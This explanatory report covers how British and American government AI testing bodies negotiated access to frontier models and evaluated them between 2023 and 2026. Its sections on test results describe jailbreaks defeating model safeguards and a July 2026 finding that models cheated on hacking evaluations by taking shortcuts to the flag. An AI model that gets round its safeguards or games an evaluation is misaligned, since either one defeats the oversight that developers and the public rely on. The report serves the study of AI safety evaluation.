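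- **2027:** still $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has put the centre's operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from other sources. The extra $5 million would still leave the centre far short of the $84 million a year that the institute estimated it would need, at a minimum, to do all the work assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI plan.

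The staff was also small. The centre had two named leaders in February 2024 and seven in April. It had around a dozen people in total that October, according to Araujo and colleagues.

Money doesn't fully explain why the team was so much smaller than the British one. In its 2025 request, NIST budgeted $163,796 a year for the most senior computer scientists, so a dozen would have cost about $2 million before benefits. The centre also had to pay for computing and contracts, and it had learned only in March that it would have any money. But pay must have made recruitment harder. The British institute's £145,000 ceiling in 2026 is worth almost $190,000 at the exchange rate CSIS used in 2024, and even that is a small fraction of what AI companies offer. According to its careers page, run by NIST, the centre now also requires American citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco.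 The citizenship rule excludes the many foreign researchers at American companies and universities.

### What a dozen people could do, and what they borrowed

A team of that size could write guidance, negotiate with developers (it later secured the agreements on access) and design some tests. By the end of July 2024 it had published draft advice on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. But it could not also employ enough virologists, weapons scientists and hackers to judge models in all the fields that worried the White House. Kelly therefore turned to outside help, some of it from Britain. The centre used the British institute's test suites and its free Inspect software.

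The centre had a consortium to bring in help from industry. According to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*, Raimondo told the Bletchley summit, "We can’t do it alone". The next day, NIST (2023) invited organisations with relevant skills to apply. By July 2024 the consortium had 280 members, including leading AI developers, universities, charities, banks and health companies. Each was supposed to contribute to at least one of nine areas of work, such as methods of red-teaming or ways to authenticate digital content. The consortium was there for expertise rather than funding, since NIST charged $1,000 a year and fees from all 280 members would have raised only $280,000.

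The group was useful for drafting standards, which tend to work better when the people who must follow them help write them. NIST had used such groups for decades. It was less suitable for judging models, because a group that includes the developers can't keep a test secret from them, and they have an interest in standards their products already meet. A member from a bank or a hospital might object, but would rarely know as much about frontier models as the developers did.

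The centre's third source of help was other federal agencies. On 20 November 2024, it launched an interagency group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it would chair, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The first members were the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department (with ten of its national laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to lend experts and equipment, develop new evaluations and carry out joint red-teaming. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military uses.

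TRAINS mattered because its members had knowledge they could not publish. If a model gives detailed instructions for part of a nuclear weapon, a computer scientist can see that the answer is fluent and that the model didn't refuse, but only someone who knows the real, secret design can tell whether the instructions would work. The Energy Department's laboratories have such people, and the NSA has some of the country's best hackers. The British government had argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests of this kind, and TRAINS let the small American centre run them without hiring the experts itself.

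NIST did not state a budget for the group or how many people or hours each agency would lend, so it is hard to know how much help the institute got. The experts still worked for their own agencies, which could recall them whenever something more urgent came up. The arrangement survived a change of president, and by May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies. Only officials with security clearances can check a finding that depends on classified knowledge.

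### What the centre inherited

NIST's reputation helped the centre with some audiences before it had done much. In July and October 2024, groups of companies wrote to Congress asking it to put the centre into law, and Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the second letter, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The centre had yet to publish any significant evaluations, so the companies may have been relying on their trust in NIST, or they may simply have preferred a voluntary tester to a regulator.

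A new unit probably inherits its parent agency's reputation for neutrality fairly easily, because its staff work under the same rules and have the same lack of regulatory power. Technical credibility is harder to pass on, since a Nobel prize for trapping atoms with lasers doesn't show that anyone at NIST can tell whether a chatbot would help to make nerve gas. The centre got most of its skill in testing AI from outside hires and other agencies, and it had to build its own record of correct findings from nothing. A bad evaluation under NIST's name could also damage the reputation of the agency's older work.

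The centre also inherited a political chain of command. The commerce secretary, who answers to the president, chose its leaders, although most NIST employees are not political appointees, as Chowdhury said. An earlier commerce secretary had tried to force out NIST's director in a 1953 dispute over a battery additive. The centre also depended on an executive order, which Donald Trump rescinded soon after returning to office in January 2025.

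The centre outlasted the order, but NIST's troubles affected it too. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees. Locascio had already left and Kelly had just announced her departure, so neither NIST nor the centre had a permanent leader. In a farewell message that Fortune quoted, Kelly wrote that no other group in the American government could match her team's technical skill. She was not a neutral judge, but if she was right, the government's best AI testers worked in a unit that Congress had never established by law. The centre still had no basis in statute in June 2026, when the House Science Committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

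## November 2023 to May 2026: negotiating access to unreleased models

Without legal powers, the British and American testers had to bargain for access to models. Access can mean anything from a login that any customer can buy to a copy of the model itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access by how deeply testers can probe a model, how much the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

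Suppose a tester wants to know whether a new model would help someone make a dangerous virus. The form of access decides how much of that question the tester can answer. From shallowest to deepest, the main forms are:

1. The public interface, after release. The tester can see what an ordinary customer gets. If the model refuses, the tester can't easily tell whether it knows the answer, and limits on the number of queries may leave too few results for reliable statistics.
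2. An early interface, before release. The tester can ask the same questions while the developer still has time to fix a problem or delay the launch.
3. A version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The tester can now find out what the model is able to explain, whatever it would tell a customer. That matters because an attacker may later find a way past the safeguards.
4. Records of the model's reasoning, which many models write out before they answer. These help the tester distinguish a model that failed from one that held back.
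5. The weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. A tester with the weights can examine the model's internal activity and retrain it, and may uncover abilities that no question would have drawn out.
6. Information about training. If the tester knows how much virology was in the training data and what the developer filtered out, it is easier to decide where to look and to check the developer's claims.

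A developer can combine these forms, for example by describing the training data without sharing the weights. Deeper access generally carries more risk for the developer. A tester who can see the probabilities behind each word of an answer can work out some details of the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers could manage most of the risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms.

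The length of access matters as much as its depth. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the UK institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The institute's 2024 article *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* estimated that even the lightest, automated round of tests took one to two weeks, including checking and reporting, and that the most thorough took several weeks. To save time, the institute designed its tests and outlined its reports before receiving a model.

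### The British request for weights

British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street in May 2023 and got each to agree to tests of its models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. His officials had negotiated that wording with the companies but not the technical details, and they then asked for the models' weights.

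The companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and if they gave the weights to one government, others would expect the same, including some that weren't democratic. Officials soon realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

The institute had asked for the weights of frontier models too early. In January 2025 it still lacked the equipment and expertise to study them. Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, told TIME that the institute would ask again, "more intensely", if it ever needed them.

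A chat interface created a different problem, because a company could watch the tests on its own servers. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the institute's tests or ask individual testers who they were, and the testers agreed to use stand-ins instead of typing classified information into the models. Irving gave the example of a harmless virus, because a model that can give detailed advice on growing one can do the same for a dangerous one.

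Each side had to trust the other, because the testers couldn't easily check that a company was keeping no logs, and without logs the company couldn't check what the testers had done with its model. Stand-ins work well for testing general laboratory skill, but they can't show whether a model has learned a particular secret.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, claimed a much firmer result that November. He said governments and AI companies had reached "a landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and he welcomed the companies' willingness to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. He called the agreement "historic" in the UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*.

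The published text is weaker. *Safety Testing* (2023), a session chair's statement published by the UK government, lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Together with ten countries and the European Union, they "recognised the importance" of governments and developers working together to test the next generation of models. They also acknowledged that models should be tested for harmful capabilities before and after release. But no company committed to giving a particular government a particular model, and the statement set no deadline, level of access or penalty.

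The statement was also vague about which government would do the testing. The participants gave governments a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". Most of the ten companies were American, so this wording made the US government mainly responsible, although the statement left other governments free to protect their own citizens from models used in their countries.

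On the day, the technology news site UKTN (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the plan was voluntary or binding. Labour, then in opposition, promised to make companies submit new models for independent tests.

The AI Security Institute's description of the deal softened over the following months. In February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that nine companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. In the institute's next report, in May, he wrote that the leading companies had agreed to "collaborate on safety evaluations", without mentioning release in that sentence.

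### The dispute of April 2024

In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK institute test their models before release. Only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, relayed the findings in its newsletter, along with the companies' objections. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without a pre-release test by the institute. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." A Meta spokesperson argued that Meta was an American company and should only have to comply with American rules. People at AI companies also mentioned the risk of leaking trade secrets and delaying launches.

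Clark had a point, because developers may keep changing a model until shortly before launch. Testers can get either an early version that differs from the released model or the final version only days before launch. For this reason, the institute later considered doing most of its work on earlier, similar models, but it didn't know how similar they had to be.

Meta's objection was consistent with the Bletchley wording, but it would have been more convincing if the company could have pointed to an American test. The US centre was still appointing its leaders that April and had no access agreements. The two governments had also just agreed that their institutes would test models jointly and share access to them, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*.

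Whether anyone broke a promise is harder to establish. The newsletter treated the episode as a strong sign that companies should not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests. A sceptical reader replied that there might never have been a commitment. One of the newsletter's writers then reviewed the evidence and concluded that the companies had probably made some sort of verbal agreement and violated its spirit, but that it would be wrong to accuse them of breaking specific written commitments. The writer gave weight to the fact that the companies hadn't denied making a promise when asked for comment.

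The companies' silence doesn't prove much, since a company gains little by publicly contradicting a prime minister while it is still negotiating with his officials. TIME's later account of the Downing Street meeting is better evidence of a verbal promise, but it covers only three companies, and Meta wasn't one of them. The accusation is therefore fairly strong against OpenAI and Anthropic, and weak against Meta. Even OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have promised access without specifying a model or a date.

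### The first confirmed tests

Hogarth had written in February 2024 that the institute had started testing "models from leading AI companies" before release. In May he mentioned only one frontier model, which he didn't name. TIME later learned from three people that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Two of them said the test found no significant new risks. These accounts are consistent with Politico's.

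Companies began to confirm early tests themselves in June, when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet and disclosed that the UK institute had already tested it. Hersey (2024) called this a rare move in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, and understood that only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had supplied models by then. OpenAI made a similar disclosure when it launched o1. In October the British and American bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during what NIST called "a limited period of pre-deployment access", and gave Anthropic their findings before the release.

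Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year* reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. TIME counted at least three that the institute had tested before launch. The institute may therefore have tested as many as 13 only after their public release, when testing can start without the company's permission.

### The American agreements of 2024

The US centre made the first formal agreements that clearly covered unreleased models. On 29 August 2024 it announced memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre would also work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with the UK institute.

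The memoranda were more definite than the Bletchley statement because they linked named companies to a named tester. They were still voluntary, and Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding. In its announcement, NIST gave no minimum time for tests, did not mention reduced safeguards or classified work, and did not explain who would decide what to publish.

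### The British memoranda of 2025

Britain's memoranda covered much more than testing, and most were vaguer about testing itself. The first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), was published in February and dealt mainly with using AI to improve public services and support the economy. In a single clause, the company and the government agreed to continue Anthropic's research with the institute into capabilities and security risks.

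The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July and mostly covered AI adoption and infrastructure. Under it, work on risks "may" include a new programme for sharing technical information with the institute. Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) mentioned a similar memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere.

Google DeepMind went furthest, in December 2025. Under the 36-month *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company will provide the institute with "priority technical access to its frontier models". This is close to what Sunak had announced two and a half years earlier, but the memorandum still does not explicitly promise access before release. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) describes a separate research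 memorandum, in which the company and the institute agreed to share models, data and ideas and to publish together. One subject of their research is how to monitor a model's written reasoning.

The memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all voluntary, and none fixes a testing period, guarantees access to a version without safeguards or settles whether a company can object to publication. The institute may have agreed such terms privately. Its public policy, set out in 2024, was to publish selected results, with restrictions that techUK (2024), the technology industry's trade body, summarised as covering proprietary, sensitive and national security information. The restriction on proprietary information gives companies some protection, since they know best which information is proprietary.

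The British memoranda also mixed testing with business. The one with Google DeepMind, for example, raised the possibility of a "Gemini for Government" offer to departments. It included an assurance that taking part would neither help nor harm the company when it competed for contracts. That assurance addresses favouritism in procurement, but a ministry that wants a company's products and investment may still be reluctant to see its own testers embarrass that company. An article in Tech Policy Press criticised the OpenAI memorandum for a different reason, arguing that sharing information about risks would keep officials focused on "bogus debates about existential risk" instead of climate costs and automated decisions.

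### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gave far more detail than the 2024 announcement. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allowed tests in classified environments, so American testers could look for secrets directly, whereas the British had agreed in 2023 to use stand-ins.

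NIST had also renegotiated the older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directions and the Trump administration's AI plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The stated aims now included understanding "the state of international AI competition". The new administration had changed the terms without passing a law. NIST again gave no minimum testing time or rule on publication.

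On the same day, the AI Security Institute announced its own partnership with Microsoft, covering tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. CEPA, an American think tank, listed OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the companies that had agreed to let Britain test their models before release. Meta, which had objected to British tests in 2024, was missing from that list and from the American one.

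### What each side gained

The companies got help that they would have struggled to buy, because state testers draw on secret intelligence that a developer cannot normally consult, even if it hires its own virologists and hackers. In 2025 the UK institute tested the biological safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks (techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests). Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the companies had given government testers deep access to their systems for this kind of work. Trust between the people involved probably helped the institute get access too. CEPA credited the institute's recruitment from DeepMind and other leading companies with winning developers' confidence.

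Beaumont reported that the institute had run exercises and briefings to prepare national security officials for what models might soon be able to do. The New York Times reported that in April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos, a model the company was keeping from the public because of its hacking ability.

Governments needed the developers more than the developers needed them. Isaac and Larter mentioned that Google DeepMind also used private testers, including Apollo Research and Dreadnode, whereas a government that lost access to an unreleased model could not get it from anyone else.

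### Whether dependence made the testers soft

This imbalance is the main reason to suspect that voluntary access makes testers lenient with the companies. TIME reported that British officials thought it far more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to antagonise them and risk losing access. Irving admitted the institute wanted to "preserve our relationships with labs", and said this was hard to avoid when everything was voluntary.

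The institute's findings look tough on developers. It found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and in May 2024 it reported that even basic jailbreaks could defeat the safeguards of the public models it had examined. After the joint test that October, the British and American testers wrote that the safeguards on Claude could be "routinely circumvented", although Anthropic had given them the model voluntarily. Anthropic still signed the 2025 memorandum and shared later models, so such criticism evidently didn't end the testers' access.

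But jailbreaks are probably the easiest bad news for a developer to accept, because its rivals' models have the same weakness, it can fix at least some of the flaws, and it can usually still launch on time. Readers cannot tell from a list of flaws whether the testers ever thought a launch should be delayed but chose not to say so. TIME noted that the institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings.

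The terms that the testers accepted show more signs of softness. Giving up on the weights in 2023 was reasonable, because the institute could not have used them. Accepting a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 two years later is harder to defend, because the institute had itself estimated that it needed more time.

The institute was also reluctant to complain in public. Politico, not the institute, revealed that three leading companies had not provided early access. A month later Hogarth wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on testing before release, without naming any that had failed to provide access. The companies may have been negotiating in good faith by then, and Anthropic shared a model within weeks. Still, a tester with a legal right to the models would have had less reason to avoid criticizing the companies. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung looked forward to a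 law that would give the institute more "power and independence", but there was still no such law in May 2026.

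## 2024: the first tests and how they worked

Testers, who sometimes had a model for a week or less, had to decide what to test. The UK institute started from the ways somebody might use a model to cause harm. For example, a novice attacking a power company would have to find a weak computer on its network, break into it and work their way to the machines that control the supply. Testers can't try this on a real power company, so they give the model tasks that resemble these steps. They then have to argue that success at the tasks is a good guide to success in a real attack.

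By October 2024 UK AISI had several testing methods, which it arranged by effort. Testers ran quick automated tests first, then moved on to slower work by human experts if the results were worrying or surprising. This saves time, but it relies on the automated tests to detect signs of danger. The institute considered it an open question how often they would miss a danger that the slower work would catch.

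### Automated question sets

A question set measures a model's knowledge and the quality of its explanations. Experts write several hundred questions with a marking guide for each, and software sends the questions to the model. A second model marks the answers, because people would take too long. Human specialists also answer some of the questions for comparison. The tests take a few days to run, not including checking and reporting.

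Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to mark, but a model can do well on them by eliminating bad answers. When the US centre tested OpenAI's o1, it rewrote five groups of questions about DNA and protein sequences so that models had to supply the answers themselves, and scores generally fell. But many of o1's new mistakes were small. For example, it got no credit for answering 380 when the correct length was 379.

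The marking can also go wrong. In the UK institute's first published test, the marking model passed fewer than 1% of the answers that human experts had failed, but it was less reliable on partly correct answers. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the human markers was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the human markers themselves.

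Question sets are weak mainly because they don't resemble real use. A person who wants to grow a virus has a long conversation with the model, makes mistakes in the lab and comes back with more questions. For this reason, the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

### Agent tasks and cyber ranges

An agent task measures whether a model can do a job rather than describe it. The testers' software runs a loop:

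1. It sends the model a goal, a list of tools (such as a command line) and a record of everything the model has done so far.
2. The model proposes an action, usually after writing out some reasoning.
3. The software carries out the action on a sealed-off virtual computer and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit, such as 100 messages.

Hacking tasks are usually "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find a string of text hidden in a computer system. A program can then mark the attempt by checking the string. Agent tasks are a kind of automated test, but a single attempt can be long. In one American set, most attempts took up to four hours, and the rules allowed ten.

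The main weakness is that the score depends on the testers' software as well as on the model, so a low score can mean that the testers built a poor agent. While testing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the UK institute found faults in its own set-up, including a Python tool that kept timing out, and the model performed better after the repairs.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to measure how far a model can get through a whole attack. A single challenge may require the model to break into one machine, while a range requires it to complete many such steps in sequence. The published British and American tests of 2024 did not use ranges. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a study from early 2026 of seven models on two custom-built ranges, and the institute used multi-step simulations again that April to test Claude Mythos.

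The institute's 2024 time estimates don't cover ranges, but ranges must take longer than single challenges because somebody has to build the network and the model has to work through all of it. Their main weakness is a lack of realism. Two ranges are a tiny sample of the world's networks, and a model that succeeds on them might fail against a company with alert security staff.

### Red-teaming and uplift studies

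In expert red-teaming, specialists spend time with a model and follow up whatever looks promising. They may work through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. Other red-teamers attack the model's safeguards. A limited exercise takes one to two weeks, and a full one takes several weeks. The main weakness is narrow coverage. Experts usually try each scenario only once, so a different expert might get a different result.

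Experts can also find out why a model failed. In the Claude test, British testers gave the model hints on some hacking challenges it had not solved. On one challenge they supplied the right strategy and part of the code, and Claude still couldn't write a working attack. That is much better evidence of inability than an automated score of zero, which could have come from a broken tool.

An uplift study measures whether a model helps people do better at a task. Ilott and Leung compared the institute's studies to randomised controlled trials. The researchers recruit people such as novices or computer science undergraduates, give some of them the model and others only ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how well they do. The comparison matters because a model may give correct instructions for something anyone could look up in ten minutes.

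Uplift studies are the slowest of these methods. They need careful design and can take several weeks, so the institute can't run one for every danger. The tasks also have to be harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. Neither joint test in 2024 included an uplift study, though the testers recommended them for later work.

### May 2024: five models without names

The UK institute published its first results on 20 May 2024, from tests run the month before. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) covers five language models that the public could already use, under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The main results were:

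- Hacking: each model had three attempts at 83 challenges for high school students, 12 for university students and 10 that experts had written privately. The best models solved more than half of the school challenges but struggled with the university ones.
- Chemistry and biology: on more than 600 private questions, most models did about as well as human experts, who could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question.
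- Working alone: the Purple and Blue models completed 20% to 40% of tasks that would take a software engineer less than an hour. They completed none of the long tasks, which could take an engineer between four and 20 hours.
- Safeguards: the testers tried four of the models. Most rarely complied when asked a harmful question directly, though the Green model did so for up to 28% of the institute's private questions. After a simple attack, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

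The private questions were a good precaution because a model may have seen a public question and its answer in training, in which case a high score shows only that it remembers. The models did about as well on the private hacking challenges as on the public ones, so memory probably doesn't explain the results. The testers also used harmless questions on similar subjects to check that their attacks on the safeguards hadn't made the models' answers much less accurate.

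The results were hard to check because the institute did not name the models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers didn't know which models the institute had tested, or whether it had the latest versions. A researcher who doubted the 28% figure could not repeat the test, because outsiders didn't know which model was Green. The institute gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so the companies could fix problems without public embarrassment.

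Knowing the models' names mattered least for the safeguards finding, because it applied to all four models. Anyone could try simple attacks on the leading public models and see whether they worked. The institute also promised to set up an outside panel to review future publications.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The two governments named the models in their next published tests. The UK institute and the US centre, both then called AI Safety Institutes (AISI), tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024 and o1 before its release in December. Each ran its own tests, and the two discussed methods and findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both acknowledged the work, but OpenAI's card left out the results.

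The testers compared each new model with several that were already public. The table gives the main scores from two summaries by US AISI and UK AISI, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Apprentice" challenges suit someone with one to three years of professional security experience.

| Test | Claude | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
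|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level hacking challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model seemed much more capable than what was already available, though the testers noted that o1 was better at challenges involving cryptography. The early version of o1 they received often made errors when it used tools or formatted its answers, so they adapted their software to help it recover. They limited their claims to that version.

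Only the US centre published biology results. It tested the models with public multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research, and gave them software for handling DNA sequences on questions where the human experts had similar tools. With that software, Claude slightly outscored the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but it was significantly worse at planning complex cloning work and correcting laboratory procedures. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) noted that the American testers were still uncertain how its biology scores translated into real-world risk. Four other federal bodies helped the centre, including the National Security Agency, whose experts reviewed records of o1's hacking attempts.

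According to Epoch AI's *o1*, the model ranked first when it was released, out of the 86 that the research group then tracked, and has since fallen to 124th of 248. The 2024 results are therefore useful as evidence of how the testers worked, but not of what the best models can do in December 2026.

### What ten attempts can prove

A score from a small test is uncertain even if the testers make no mistakes. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 3 of 10 attempts. Its true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of attempts, might be 30%, but a weaker model could have been lucky and a stronger one unlucky. A common way to express this is the 95% Wilson interval. With n attempts, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

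(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The interval runs from about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and from about 22% to 40% for 30 in 100, which is the same observed rate.

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the tester can say that the model can sometimes do the task, but not that it usually fails, since the true rate could be above 50%. With 30 in 100, the tester can reasonably say that it usually fails. The larger test also allows some comparisons. If a second model succeeds in 5 of 10 attempts, its interval is about 24% to 76%, which overlaps too much with the first model's for the tester to say which is better. If the second model succeeds in 50 of 100, its interval is about 40% to 60%, and the tester can fairly call it better.

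A low success rate offers limited reassurance about misuse, because an attacker can try again. An attacker with a 30% chance each time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97% of the time. The hacking scores in the table therefore count a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in any of ten attempts. Showing that a model can't solve a challenge is harder, because even after ten failures the interval for its success rate goes up to about 28%.

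In the American hacking tests, o1 solved 18 of the 40 public challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The testers reported a margin of about 8 percentage points on each score, but this was one standard error. The 95% margins are roughly twice as wide and overlap heavily. However, both models attempted the same challenges, and o1 solved all 14 that the other model solved, plus four more. If the models were equally good, the chance of one model solving all four challenges on which they differed would be one in eight. This is weak evidence that o1 was better, and confirming it would take a much larger set of challenges.

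Claude's own scores also moved between the two joint tests. In November's technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that it solved 5 of 14 apprentice-level challenges (36%), and a month later it solved 6 of 13 (46%). Its score for improving machine-learning models fell from 57% to 49%. The reason is unclear, because the first test used a pre-release version, the second allowed longer attempts, and the later average leaves out one of the tasks. A gap of eight or ten points between two companies' models in these tests was therefore too small to prove much.

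The December report also gives o1's score on the apprentice-level challenges as 46% in one place and 36% in another, and the public summary uses 36%. Readers could spot the discrepancy because the testers had published so much detail.

The Wilson interval accounts for chance variation in the scores, but not for how much higher a model might have scored with a better prompt or a better-built agent.

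### Inspect and the checking of results

The UK institute released Inspect, its free testing software, to the public in May 2024. In the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), ministers called Inspect the first such platform led by a state body to be released for wider use.

Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, standardises how testers write, run and record an evaluation. Its guide, *Inspect*, describes three main parts of an evaluation. The dataset holds the questions or tasks, with the correct answers or marking guidance. The solver controls what happens to each question. It may simply pass the question to the model, or it may run a long agent task with tools. The scorer marks the result. Inspect then saves a log, which anyone with the file can read one question at a time. To repeat the test on another company's model, a tester changes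 the model's name in the command.

The US centre adapted its hacking and machine-learning tasks to Inspect for the joint tests. METR, the evaluator formerly called ARC Evals, built its own testing platform on Inspect. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*.

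The most informative adopter was Apollo Research, a private evaluator that already had its own software. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo switched after a three-month trial, even though it expected to lose some control over the design, wait longer for new features and perhaps spend weeks moving its old tests across. It switched partly because converting tests into its partners' formats had been painful, and partly because the British developers answered hard questions within hours and often added features the next morning. Apollo's willingness to accept the drawbacks shows that its specialists had looked closely at the British team's work and thought it was good.

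Sharing software matters most for a new organisation. In May 2024 the UK institute had existed under that name for six months and had almost no published results, so outsiders had little reason to trust its findings. With Inspect, they could read the code to see exactly how it ran an agent, and try it on a model they knew. If they had a log, they could also check whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because a tool crashed.

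An outside team could come close to repeating much of the American hacking test, because the 40 challenges, the software and the finished models were all available, though the centre had fixed bugs in some challenges. Nobody outside the British institute could repeat its hacking test on the 32 challenges it kept private. The institute had a good reason for this, since published answers can end up in a model's training data, but readers had to judge those results partly by the quality of the work they could see.

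### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, argued more broadly that tests of this kind suit the companies and predict little about what happens when people use the models in practice.

The complaint about companies is partly justified, because developers controlled early access and could benefit from saying that a government had tested their models. But the joint test of Claude named the model and reported an unflattering result, that its safeguards were weak.

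The complaint that the tests might not predict real-world performance is stronger, and the testers had largely conceded it. In May 2024 the UK institute said it was "acutely aware" that models might perform differently in its tests than in the world. It also did not guarantee that its apprentice-level challenges resembled an apprentice's real work. Its hacking prompts were often only a line or two long, while a real attacker would probably guide and correct the model and do some of the work himself.

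The institute refused to certify models as safe, and both joint reports warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model was fit for release. This makes it harder for a company to present a test as official approval. But it doesn't make the tests better at prediction, and a tester that never says whether a model is safe is hard to prove wrong.

The institute's later work on methods is a better answer. In 2025 it published statistical techniques for analysing complicated evaluations, a way to check how reliable automated markers are, and a protocol for drawing out what a model can do. In 2026 the institute and the security company Irregular found that testers need to let recent models work for much longer to see their full hacking ability.

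That finding casts doubt on a 2024 judgement by the US centre's testers, who suggested that allowing more than 100 messages per challenge would make only a modest difference. They had found that Claude's success rate would have been less than 1% lower with 50 messages instead of 100. They may have been right about Claude, but a month later o1 was still solving more challenges at a point where the other models had mostly stopped improving.

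In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. A model that reaches the flag by a shortcut gets the mark without showing the skill the test was meant to measure, so some of the scores are harder to trust. Publishing this about its own tests was awkward for the institute, and is evidence of its honesty.

The institute has also begun to study real use more directly. For example, it analysed 177,000 tools that people had built for AI agents, and studied how people use chatbots for political information. This work partly answers the Ada Lovelace Institute, but it doesn't show whether a high score on a hacking test predicts more hacking. To learn that, researchers would have to compare test scores with what criminals later did with the same models. In 2024 the American testers recommended gathering such evidence, much of which the companies hold.

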